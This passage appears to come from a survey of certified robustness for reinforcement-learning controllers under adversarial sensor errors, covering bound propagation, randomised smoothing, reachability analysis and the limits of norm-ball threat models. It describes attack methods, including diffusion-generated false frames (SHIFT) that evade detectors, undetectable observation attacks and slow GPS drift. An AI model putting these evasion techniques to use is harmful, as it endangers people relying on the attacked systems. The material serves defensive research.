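The true readings are 1.0 and 0.9, so braking scores 1.8 and coasting 0.8. The adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.2. As in the one-neuron example, interval bound propagation tracks only ranges:

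1. x₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ is between 0.7 and 1.1.
2. Their sum is between 1.5 and 2.3, and so is h₁. Their difference is between −0.3 and 0.5, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.5.
3. Braking therefore scores between 1.0 and 2.3, and coasting between 0.7 and 1.2.

The two ranges overlap, so intervals can't prove that the car brakes. But braking could score 1.0 only if x₁ were both 0.8 and 1.2, which is impossible.

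Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping each quantity as a formula in the readings. The lead of braking over coasting is h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.7. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, because the sum is always positive. The neuron h₂ bends at zero, but on this range it never rises above the straight line 0.625(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1875. Substituting both gives

brake − coast ≥ −0.25x₁ + 2.25x₂ − 1.075

The right-hand side is smallest when x₁ is 1.2 and x₂ is 0.7, where it equals 0.2. Braking therefore scores highest on every allowed observation, which proves that no allowed perturbation can change the controller's action.

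In a deeper network, the program draws such lines for every neuron that can bend and substitutes them layer by layer, from the scores back to the readings. Zhang and colleagues computed an upper bound on how far each other action's score could exceed the chosen action's score. If no bound is above zero, the action is certified.

A failed proof does not show that an attack exists. In the 2020 tests on Pong, SA-DQN trained with gradient search won by the maximum of 21 points under attack, but the program could not certify any of the agent's actions. SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation got the same score, and the program certified every action because training with the relaxation had made the bounds tight as well as small.

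If the controller outputs a continuous command, the same method gives a limit on how far the command can move. In all five robot tasks, the limit was a few times smaller for SA-DDPG than for the agents without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues did not turn this limit into a guarantee on the return, because that also requires bounds on the robot's dynamics and rewards.

### From fixed actions to a fixed run

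Suppose a deterministic controller visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on when nobody attacks it, and a program has certified its action at each of them. Then no allowed attack changes the run. The proof is by induction:

1. The run starts in s₀ with or without an attack, because the adversary cannot change the true state.
2. Suppose the attacked run is in the same state sₜ as the clean run at step t. The observation lies in B(sₜ), so the controller takes its certified action. The reward and the next state are then the same as in the clean run.

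If the environment is random, the argument applies to each run separately, with the random events held fixed. It holds regardless of the adversary's memory or strategy.

The proof needs certificates only at the states that the run visits. Certifying every possible state is usually impossible, because in a state space without gaps, a controller certified at every state would take the same action everywhere. The 2024 assumption of Li and colleagues has the same consequence. This also limits the result of Nie and colleagues that an attack does no harm if the certified radius is at least ε at every state. A useful controller can meet that condition only if there are gaps between the possible states, as there may be between images from a game.

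Zhang and colleagues measured how many actions they could certify for SA-DQN with convex relaxation over 50 runs of each game, allowing changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. The last column shows the score under a ten-step gradient attack.

| Game | Share of actions certified | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.000 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 1.000 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
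| BankHeist | 0.984 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| RoadRunner | 0.475 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

On Pong, the certificates guarantee the score of every run tested. They don't cover runs from other starting conditions, which are too numerous to check one by one. But if 50 independently sampled runs are all fully certified, we can be 95% confident that at least 94% of all such runs would be too.

A rate of 0.984 gives no bound on how much an attack can lower the score. At the first uncertified step, the adversary may be able to change the action and lead the agent to a state that the clean run never visited. The certificates for the remaining steps apply to states that the agent may no longer reach. If the robot on a ledge has one uncertified action at the start of a 1,000-step run, 99.9% of its actions are certified, but it may still fall at once and lose nearly all its reward.

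To bound the return, we would have to follow every action the adversary might cause. If n steps are uncertified and each allows m actions, there are mⁿ runs to follow (the paper prints nᵐ). With two possible actions at each uncertified step, a 1,000-step run of BankHeist with about 16 such steps would require 65,536 runs. For RoadRunner, with 525 uncertified steps, the number of runs has 159 digits. These counts are too low if the runs the adversary causes contain more uncertified steps than the original run.

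RoadRunner's low rate doesn't show that the agent is fragile, either. The attack did not lower its score.

### Certificates at run time

All these proofs start from the true state, but a deployed controller has only the observation ŝ. When the perturbation set is a norm ball, ŝ is enough to start a proof, because if ŝ is within ε of the true state, the true state is also within ε of ŝ.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes a method called CARRL. At every decision, CARRL uses a trained Q-network to compute a lower bound on each action's value over the ball around ŝ, then chooses the action with the highest lower bound.

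Suppose a robot can pass in front of a pedestrian or wait. At the reported position, the network assigns a value of 8 to passing and 5 to waiting. Within the allowed error, the value of passing could be as low as 2, while the value of waiting is always at least 4. An ordinary agent would pass, but CARRL waits. CARRL applies the maximin rule without memory, so its belief set is the whole ball around the latest observation.

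The proof guarantees that the network's value for waiting is at least 4 in the true state. As with the maximin rule in the ring, this does not guarantee the robot's return. Kumar and colleagues point out that the proof covers the network's estimate, not the reward the agent will actually earn.

A run-time certificate can also prove that an ordinary controller chose the same action it would have chosen from the true state. The certificate must show that the action is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around ŝ, which contains the true state. To prove that no other false report could have changed the action, it must show the same for a ball of radius 2ε, because another report may lie on the opposite side of the true state from ŝ.

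Everett and colleagues left continuous actions and errors outside norm balls to future work. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) say in *CROP* that their method is suitable only for environments with few measurements.

### Adding noise to the observations

Unlike bound propagation, which uses the network's internal structure, randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to the network's input, so that a small shift by the adversary is hard to distinguish from the noise.

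In the policy smoothing of Kumar and colleagues, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its observation and acts on the result. A researcher runs this noisy agent many times without an attack and records how often a chosen outcome occurs, such as a return of at least 80. If the probability of the outcome is at least p, then under any attack of total size B it is still at least

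Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. An attack with B = σ reduces this to 0.645, and Φ(0.645) is 0.74.

| Size of the attack | Guaranteed probability when p = 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5σ | 0.87 |
| σ | 0.74 |
| 2σ | 0.36 |
| 3σ | 0.09 |

The outcome can be any yes-or-no fact about the run. If it is "the robot never fell", the formula gives a safety guarantee, but when B = σ the robot could still fall in up to 26% of attacked runs. Kumar and colleagues also apply the formula to every possible score to get a lower bound on the average return.

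The researcher has to estimate p from a limited number of runs, which weakens the guarantee a little. If 9,500 of 10,000 runs succeed, the lower 95% confidence limit for p is about 0.946, and the guarantee for B = σ falls from 0.74 to 0.73.

The certificate applies to the noisy agent, not to the original network. With more noise, the certificate can cover a larger attack, but the agent's task also becomes harder, so p falls. Kumar and colleagues therefore also added noise during training.

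### Why an adversary that reacts needs its own proof

For a single decision, the formula follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Without an attack, the noisy observation has a Gaussian distribution centred on the true value, and an attack moves the centre by at most B. Among all outcomes with probability p before the move, the one whose probability falls most is that the noisy observation lies on a particular side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The formula above gives the probability of this outcome after the move.

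The proof for a single decision doesn't cover a run of many observations, because the adversary can react to what has happened so far. The noise at the first step affects the agent's action, and the adversary may see that action before it chooses its second shift. The second shift then depends on earlier noise, so the noisy observations of the whole run no longer form one Gaussian with a shifted mean.

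Kumar and colleagues extend the result for a single decision to a sequence of decisions in three steps. First, they show that an adversary gains nothing by randomising. Second, they show that once the past is fixed, the worst possible loss from the remaining shifts depends only on their combined size, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. They can therefore merge the last two shifts into one earlier shift of the same combined size without changing the bound. Third, they repeat this until the whole budget is on the first number in the first observation, where the single-decision result applies.

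This means that no adversary can do more harm than the first-step attack does in the worst possible environment, not that a real adversary should attack only the first observation. The worst environment is a one-step game that the agent wins if its first noisy reading is below a threshold. The guarantee is exact in that game, so improving the formula requires some knowledge of the environment.

### How the budget adds up over a run

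Unlike an SA-MDP, policy smoothing has one budget B for the whole run, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared ℓ2 sizes of all the shifts. An adversary that makes a shift of size ε at each of H steps therefore needs B = ε√H, which is 10ε for 100 steps.

An ℓ∞ bound becomes a much larger bound when converted to the ℓ2 norm. A change of 1/255 in every pixel of an 84 × 84 image has an ℓ2 size of 0.33, and over 100 images the total is 3.3. To keep B equal to σ, the agent would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 to pixel values between 0 and 1, which would destroy the picture. Policy smoothing therefore cannot match SA-DQN's certificates on Pong, at least at this budget.

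Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks with 10,000 runs each. In Cartpole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agent's guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended agent's measured score under attack. For a full game of Pong, the guarantee was too low to be useful. The guarantee has to hold even if one false observation spoils all later rewards, but the points in a game of Pong are nearly independent. An adversary that spreads its budget B evenly over n points has only B/√n for each.

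### Smoothing each decision

Wu and colleagues also used noise to certify single actions. At each step, their smoothed agent averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. The action cannot change under any shift with an ℓ2 size below

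r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, the certified radius r is 0.042. Since the averages are estimated from samples, the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

The range of a Q-network's values is not known in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimated it from a set of states and cut off values outside it. If the range in the example were ten times as wide, the rescaled averages could be 0.53 and 0.50, and the radius would shrink to 0.004. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) avoid this problem in *Breaking the Barrier* by recording how often each action ranks first among the noisy copies. These shares always lie between 0 and 1. If the best action ranks first in 90% of the copies and the runner-up in 10%, the radius for σ = 0.1 is 0.128.

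*CROP* gives two bounds on returns. One is obtained by adding noise throughout the run and comparing percentiles of the return. If ε is σ/10 and the run has 100 steps, the noisy agent's median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of its returns without an attack. With 2,500 steps, the percentile falls to about 0.00003%, which is too low to estimate from a reasonable number of runs. The proof in *CROP* treats the shifts as fixed before the run, but a theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same percentile for an adversary that reacts during the run.

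The other bound comes from a program that searches the runs an attack could cause. At each state, the program computes how far the adversary would have to shift the observation before each alternative action becomes possible. It follows every action within the budget, and the lowest return it finds is a guaranteed minimum. The budget applies to each step, as in an SA-MDP, so the bound has no √H penalty for long runs. But the environment must be deterministic, and the number of branches can become very large, even though the program skips states it has already examined and branches that can't lower the minimum.

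Wu and colleagues applied their certificates to agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, RADIAL had the largest certified radii. For some Freeway agents, the guaranteed minimum score equalled the score under a gradient attack over a wide range of budgets, so the bound was tight at those budgets. On Pong, SA-DQN with convex relaxation did best, but the search gave useful guarantees only for small budgets. Some agents with equal scores under attack had very different guarantees.

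### When the scores of smoothed agents mislead

The proofs for smoothed agents usually cover only small attacks, so papers also report scores under larger ones. Sun and colleagues (not the group behind PA-AD) found that these scores had made smoothed agents look more robust than they were, because the usual gradient attack ignores the noise the agent will add. Their version adds the same kind of noise while searching for a harmful shift.

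Both attacks were tested on agents trained for the study, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. The usual attack reduced the score by 23.6% on average over three games, and the new one by 61.8%. On RoadRunner, the score was 47,480 without an attack, 17,740 under the usual attack and 0 under the new one. No such difference appeared for smoothed PPO agents.

Earlier smoothed agents had a more basic weakness. Their designers usually added noise to a network trained without it, which lowered the score without an attack and barely improved the score under attack.

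None of this contradicts the certificates. In an 84 × 84 image, changing every pixel by 0.05 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.2, more than 30 times the radius of 0.128 in the voting example. The misleading figures were test scores for perturbations far larger than any proof covered. Kumar and colleagues had already noted that their attack did little damage to smoothed agents, and that they could not tell whether the guarantee was loose or the attack was weak.

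### Following the set of reachable states

To prove that a robot never enters an unsafe set, a program can follow all the states the robot might be in. This is closed-loop reachability analysis, where "closed loop" means that the controller and the physical system are analysed together. With a bounded measurement error, one step works as follows:

1. Start with a set X that contains every possible true state.
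2. Enlarge X by ε in every direction to get all possible observations.
3. Use bound propagation to find a set that contains every action the controller might take on them.
4. Apply the equations of motion to the states and actions to get a set that contains every possible next state.

If no set touches the unsafe region during T steps, the robot is safe for that long, whatever the adversary reports. If a new set also lies entirely inside the one it came from, the robot is safe forever, because repeating the step can never lead outside. (For a system that moves continuously, the program must also cover the times between steps.)

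The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow with time. For example, suppose a cart at position x should stay near 0. Its controller moves it by −0.5 times the reported position, which can be wrong by up to 0.1. The next position is then 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.05, so a cart far from 0 always moves closer to it. But a program that uses plain intervals computes a range that grows. If x is between −1 and 1, the movement is between −0.55 and 0.55, and the program adds these two ranges to get a next position anywhere between −1.55 and 1.55.

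| Step | True limit on distance from 0 | Limit from plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 2.375 |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 3.6125 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 63.3 |

If there is a wall at 1.2, intervals cannot prove safety for even one step, because they do not keep track of the fact that the cart moves left when it is on the right. An analysis that keeps the movement as a formula in x finds the true limit of 0.55. Since this is less than 1, one step is enough to prove that the cart never hits the wall.

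Neural networks and nonlinear dynamics make the formulas inexact, so the program must add a margin at every step. The enlarged set becomes the input to the next step, where more neurons can behave nonlinearly and the linear bounds become looser. The shape of the sets causes further growth. If a system rotates its state by 45 degrees per step and the program encloses the result in an upright square each time, the square's sides grow by a factor of √2 per step, or 32 over ten steps, even though the true set stays the same size.

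More flexible shapes reduce this growth but take longer to compute. A program can also split the starting set into small pieces and analyse each one separately. Halving the range of every variable gives 4 pieces for a system with two variables and 4,096 for one with twelve.

These tools therefore handle small systems. In ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition where developers run their verification tools on shared problems, the problems with neural network controllers had between two and twelve state variables up to 2024, compared with 376 for the simulated Humanoid. The largest problems were models of a quadrotor and an aeroplane, and the controllers had at most a few hundred neurons. Most of these problems had an uncertain starting state but no measurement error.

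A controller that acts on camera images is harder to verify, because the program cannot add the adversary's changes until it has a model of which images the camera could produce from each position in the set.

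## Do norm balls describe the sensor errors that matter?

The certificates in the previous section cover only errors inside a stated set, which is nearly always a norm ball. A ball is explicit, so anyone who knows the true and reported values can check whether a guarantee covered a particular error. It is also simple to compute with, and most of the certificates' proofs depend on that simplicity. An ℓ∞ ball lets each reading vary separately between two limits, as bound propagation requires, and the formula for Gaussian smoothing depends only on the ℓ2 size of the error.

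A guarantee over a ball also holds whatever caused the error. A car that is safe for every GPS error of up to one metre is safe whether the error comes from a reflection off a building or from an attacker. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each cause is, but must know that real errors stay inside the ball. The ball should also not be much larger than the real errors, or the controller will give up reward to guard against readings that never occur.

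### One budget for every measurement

An ℓ∞ ball allows every measurement to shift by up to the same amount. Chen and colleagues tested how shifts in individual measurements affect an ordinary PPO policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 measurements. They added a constant offset to one measurement at a time and averaged the total reward over 20 episodes. Without an offset, the average was 3,548. The table shows the results for five of the measurements.

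| Measurement | Offset 0.1 | Offset 0.2 | Offset 0.3 | Offset 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Leg joint angle | 3,498 | 3,541 | 3,154 | 3,098 |
| Height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,435 | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

An offset of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity reduced the robot's reward by 88%, while the same offset in the torso's angle did not reduce it at all. Height was the most sensitive measurement for offsets up to 0.3, but angular velocity was at 0.4. Rescaling the measurements once would therefore not make them equally sensitive at every budget. The experiment used one policy and shifted each measurement in only one direction, so these are not worst-case figures.

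In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) perturbed the readings of a simulated four-wheeled robot on its way to a goal and found that the direction of the perturbation also mattered. When they spread the perturbation evenly over the readings, the robot strayed a little but still arrived. When they concentrated the same budget on the readings from in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. An adversary faces this choice under an ℓ2 budget, because a large shift in one reading leaves less for the others, but under an ℓ∞ budget it can shift every reading by the full amount at once.

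### Sets built from a tolerated loss

Chen and colleagues replace the ball with a box that has a separate width for each measurement i in each state s:

B_r(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ rᵢ(s) for every i }

Instead of ε, the designer chooses β, the amount of discounted return that the policy may lose. Ideally, the boxes would be as large as possible, on average over the states the policy visits, without letting any adversary cause a loss of more than β. Solving this exactly is impractical because an attack changes which states the robot visits. Chen and colleagues therefore use the states it visits without an attack, and add a penalty on changes in its action probabilities, since the two sets of states stay similar if the actions do. After some further approximations, the width is

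rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / mᵢ(s)

Here gᵢ measures how quickly the expected advantage of the robot's action changes as measurement i shifts. The number mᵢ is larger when the policy reacts more strongly to that measurement, and κ is a single number that rises with β. If κ = 1, a measurement with g = 0.1 and m = 3 may shift by 0.3, while one with g = 0.4 and m = 12 may shift by 0.05.

The tolerance β is easier to compare across policies than ε. On HalfCheetah, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10, the worst of four attacks reduced PPO's discounted return of 421.5 by 253.5, but reduced SA-PPO's return of 349.4 by only 1.4. With boxes built for β = 20, the losses of the four policies tested ranged from 4.2 to 19.9. Over 48 combinations of robot, training method and tolerance, the worst measured loss stayed within β in 77% of cases and within 1.25β in 85%. But some losses far exceeded β, such as SA-PPO's loss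 of 128 on Walker2d with a tolerance of 40.

A policy with a small discounted loss can still have many late failures. On Hopper, boxes built for β = 40 kept SA-PPO's discounted loss to about 31, yet its total reward per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen and colleagues also had to set the penalty weight separately for each robot and training method. They ignored correlations between measurements and have not used the boxes in training.

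These boxes describe how much sensor error the policy can tolerate. A fragile policy gets small boxes however accurate its sensors are. The boxes are most useful when compared with a sensor's specification. If a height sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres in a state where the box allows 2, the designer knows which sensor to improve.

### Frames that a game cannot produce

Most images in an ℓ∞ ball around a camera frame are that frame with noise added. Sun and Zheng give the example of a white bar in the game Pong that always has a brightness of 236 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack with a budget of 15/255 can turn the bar's pixels into a mixture of values between 221 and 251, which the game would never display.

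Sun and Zheng's diffusion defence exploits this and doesn't require a known budget. On Freeway, an agent they trained for changes of 1/255 scored 28.8 when the PA-AD attack changed pixels by up to 15/255, while SA-DQN scored 0. The noise makes the image hard for an ordinary network to interpret but doesn't change where the cars are on the road.

An ℓ∞ ball can also exclude small changes that matter. Suppose the ball in Pong covers four pixels, each differing from the background by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing it somewhere else changes eight pixels by 0.6, which puts the new frame at an ℓ2 distance of 1.7 from the original. Noise that changes all 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame by 15/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 4.9. An ℓ∞ budget of 15/255 permits this noise but excludes the smaller change of redrawing the Pong ball.

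None of this applies to a GPS reading, because any point within a metre of a car is somewhere the car could be. The norm ball therefore contains plausible false reports, which a noise filter can't recognise from a single reading.

### Realistic frames that show something false

Diffusion models can also serve the attacker. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack called SHIFT, which has no norm limit. (The group includes Sun and Zheng.) SHIFT creates a false frame as follows:

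1. A diffusion model, trained on clean runs, generates a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions.
2. While it does so, the program steers the frame towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low value in the true state.
3. The program also steers it towards images that an autoencoder can reproduce accurately. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This one has seen only clean frames, so it reproduces unrealistic images poorly.

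SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues the true history. For example, when a car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian from the image. SHIFT-I continues the history the agent has been shown, so it can build an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk.

The table gives average scores over ten runs when SHIFT attacked every frame. Without an attack, an ordinary Q-network scored 34.1 on Freeway and 40.3 in a driving simulator. DMBP is another defence that uses a diffusion model to recover the true frame.

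| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Driving, SHIFT-O | Driving, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sun and Zheng's diffusion defence | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Sun and Zheng found that an agent gets about 21 on Freeway by always moving forward, whatever it sees, so SA-DQN and WocaR may not be robust there even though they seem to keep more than half the score. In the driving simulator, all three agents trained against norm-bounded attacks scored lower than the undefended one, although they may also have driven worse without an attack. On Pong, all three scored close to the minimum of −21. These results are consistent with their certificates, which cover only small changes to each pixel.

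SHIFT was also hard to detect on Freeway. Two detectors that track the difference between consecutive frames caught every attack with a budget of 15/255 but missed both versions of SHIFT. A third, designed to recognise diffusion-generated images, flagged 95% of ordinary generated frames but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. It had not been trained on SHIFT's frames, so one trained on them might do better.

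Sun and colleagues argue that attackers face a trade-off between making a false frame change the meaning of the scene, follow naturally from the frames before it, and stay close to the truth. They claim that existing attacks achieve at most two of these goals. Pixel noise with a small budget doesn't change the scene's meaning. SHIFT-O makes a pedestrian vanish between one frame and the next, which a careful observer might notice. SHIFT-I's false frames are consistent with one another, but a single true frame would expose the attack.

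They call this trade-off fundamental, but their evidence is a comparison of existing attacks rather than a proof. They leave open whether a better attack could combine all three properties. The trade-off also seems specific to images. A false GPS reading can drift gradually, stay within half a metre of the truth and still determine whether a car hits a wall.

### Rotation, blur and brightness

An image can also change without an attacker, such as when someone knocks a camera slightly out of line. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that research on worst-case noise has neglected such changes. Korkmaz tested six of them on five Atari games: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifting, compression artefacts and a change of perspective. None of the six changes depends on information about the agent's network.

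Korkmaz compared a change of perspective, which moved the corners of the image by one to three pixels, with a standard attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the agent's preferred action. The change of perspective lowered the score at least as much in all five games. On Riverraid, the score was 486 with the change of perspective and 1,168 under the standard attack. The change of perspective also kept the frames closer to the originals, by a measure designed to match human perception.

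Korkmaz also concludes that agents with certified adversarial training are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes. Sun and colleagues later tried four of the changes on both kinds of agent:

| Change | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DQN | Freeway, ordinary | Freeway, SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
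| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN did better in five of the eight comparisons and worse in two. These results support the claim that norm-trained agents remain vulnerable to other changes, since SA-DQN lost nearly every point on Pong under three of the four changes. They don't support the stronger claim that such training generally makes agents more vulnerable. DMBP did much better than either agent on Pong, scoring between 14.6 and 20, because these changes leave the ball and paddles in the same positions relative to each other.

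### Drift, delay and lost readings

An SA-MDP lets the adversary pick a new error at every step. Liang and colleagues compare this to a wind that blows hard southeast one moment and northwest the next. Their limit on how much the error can change between steps prevents such jumps, but a limit above 2ε has no effect, because the error can then jump from one side of the ball to the other.

A norm ball can cover persistent errors too, but it may have to be very large. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its position reports arrive half a second late. Each report is then 10 metres behind the car. If the link fails for three seconds and the controller keeps using the last report, the error grows by another 60 metres.

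A ball with a radius of 60 metres covers both cases. But it also lets the adversary report a position 60 metres ahead of the car or off to one side, whereas a late report can only show where the car has been. The controller may also know that no report has arrived. Modelling this requires an extra "no reading" observation, which is not a point in any ball around the car.

### Attacks limited by detection

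Attackers may care less about the size of an error than about whether anyone notices it. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) therefore limits the adversary by statistical detectability, and its attacks remain undetectable even with large budgets. Sun and colleagues say this condition requires attacked runs to have the same probability distribution as normal ones, and that the method doesn't scale to images.

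We can see how much harm such an attack can do in the three-state ring. Suppose the three starting states are equally likely and the agent uses the policy that is best without attacks. With correct observations, it sees S1 followed by S2 forever, S2 forever, or S3 forever, each with probability 1/3. An adversary can produce the same three sequences from the wrong starting states:

| True start | What the agent sees | What the agent does | Return |
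|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | S2 forever | Stays in S1 | 0 |
| S2 | S3 forever | Stays in S2 | 100 |
| S3 | S1, then S2 forever | Moves to S1 and stays there | 0 |

Each sequence still has probability 1/3, so no test of the observations can reveal the attack as long as the agent doesn't see its rewards. The attack reduces the average return from 100 to 33.3. An adversary that doesn't need to avoid detection can reduce it to 0.

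### A bound measured in metres

For GPS, designers can base a bound on measured errors. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) studied small delivery drones that avoid each other by changing speed. Each drone broadcasts its own GPS position, so an error can affect everything a drone knows about the traffic around it. Signal reflections between tall buildings cause errors of 10 to 60 metres. Zongo and colleagues therefore let the adversary shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, each speed by up to 2 metres per second and each heading by up to 5 degrees.

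In their model, each observation is false with probability R. They compared an ordinary policy with a robust policy trained on false observations, over 100 simulated episodes at each value of R. The ordinary policy had almost no near collisions (two drones coming within 100 metres of each other) up to R = 0.25, and the robust policy had almost none up to R = 0.35. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy had about 18 per episode and the robust policy about 5.

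The physical units also show how demanding the problem is. If one drone's reported position is off by 60 metres east and 60 metres north, and the other's by 60 metres west and 60 metres south, their reported relative position is wrong by 170 metres. The reported positions must therefore be at least 270 metres apart for one pair of reports to guarantee that the drones are at least 100 metres apart.

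The results don't show that the robust policy can handle every error of this size. The attack shifts each reading in the direction that most reduces the estimated value of the observed situation. It therefore tends to make traffic look more dangerous than it is, whereas an adversary trying to cause a collision might make another drone look farther away. Zongo and colleagues prove that their formula is close to the lowest such value when errors are small, but 60 metres may not be small enough. They also compared the robust policy only with a non-robust one.

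Zongo and colleagues' model assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Real GPS attackers can match the true signal, capture the receiver and then slowly pull the reported position away. At half a metre per second, the error takes two minutes to reach 60 metres, and a drone might mistake the drift for wind. After that, the error exceeds the bound. The researchers expect their robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. Their model also leaves out delays and lost messages.

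### Putting richer errors into B(s)

A defender of the SA-MDP can reply that these objections apply to norm balls and not to the model. Zhang and colleagues define B(s) as a set of states, which can have any shape. It could contain every rotation of an image by up to one degree, or every version of a street scene with a pedestrian removed.

The theorems for a fixed policy support this reply. The proof that the worst-case operator is a contraction does not depend on the shape of B(s), so the worst-case value is still unique, and the adversary still faces an ordinary MDP. The bound on the loss from changes in action probabilities also holds if δ is the largest change over the new set. To model delays, the adversary's state has to include recent true states, just as it includes the latest error when errors drift slowly.

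Limits on detectability are harder to include. In the ring, the adversary had to show each of the three sequences equally often, so what it could show after starting in S1 depended on what it showed after starting in S2 or S3. Separate lists of allowed observations for each state can't express that condition.

The computational tools depend much more on the shape of the set:

| Allowed errors | Effect on the tools |
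|---|---|
| A box with different widths | Bound propagation works as before |
| Rotations of an image | The program has to bound every pixel over a range of angles |
| Realistic false images | No explicit description exists, so a program can only search for bad examples |

If the width of the norm ball depends on the true state, which the controller doesn't know, a run-time certificate also can't use the same ball around the reading as around the true state. For example, if a distance sensor can be wrong by 1% of the true distance, a reading of 101 metres could come from any distance between 100 and about 102 metres. The controller has to work out this range from B(s), which is easy for one distance but hard for an image, and requires a reliable estimate of the sensor's errors.

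Richer perturbation sets for different states also overlap more, which lowers the best return any policy can guarantee. If an attacker can remove a pedestrian from the image without leaving a trace, a controller that relies only on the current image must treat every crosswalk that looks empty as possibly occupied. Better training can't remove this uncertainty. The controller needs other information, such as memory of earlier frames that showed the pedestrian or a second sensor the attacker can't reach.

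## What more does a safety certificate need?

Suppose a program has proved that a controller never steers a car into a wall as long as every GPS reading is within one metre of the truth. To conclude that the car is safe to drive, we need five premises:

1. The real GPS error never exceeds one metre.
2. The equations of motion in the proof describe the real car.
3. The proved property is a safety property, such as never touching the wall, and not just a high return.
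4. The proof covers the whole drive.
5. People use the car only in the conditions that the proof assumed.

We can check premises 3 and 4 by reading the theorem. The other three are claims about the physical world, so they need evidence from outside the proof.

### Error bounds learned from data

Unlike a GPS receiver, a neural network that estimates a car's position from camera images does not come with a specification. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) shows how to derive an error limit for such a network from its training data. The method assumes that the error grows by at most L per metre away from the training positions. If the error at those positions is at most e₀, then d metres away it is at most e₀ + Ld. With e₀ = 0.1 metres and L = 0.2, the error half a metre from a training position is at most 0.2 metres.

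But errors also push the car away from the training positions, where the errors can be larger. Let d now be the distance the car would stray without any perception error, and let M be the furthest that one metre of error can push it off course. The error e then satisfies e ≤ e₀ + L(d + Me). If LM is below 1, this gives

e ≤ (e₀ + Ld)/(1 − LM)

The published formula leaves out the L in front of d. With d = 0.5 and M = 2, the limit is 0.33 metres, and the car stays within 1.17 metres of its training positions. With M = 5 there is no limit, because each error can cause another just as large. The controller therefore has to react weakly enough to its camera to keep M small.

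In a driving simulator, controllers designed this way stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed. The network needed about 30,000 training images for a single known route. The number of samples needed to estimate L also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The basic method assumes that the image depends only on the car's state. Fog or an attacker's sticker can change the image without changing the car's state, and the limit does not cover these changes.

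### Conformal prediction

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), describes a statistical method that doesn't need the error to change gradually:

1. Make K test runs in which the true state is known, and record the largest error in each run.
2. Sort the K recorded errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ, and use the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the limit.

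If a new run comes from the same distribution as the test runs, all its errors stay within this limit with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, because the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all K + 1 runs.

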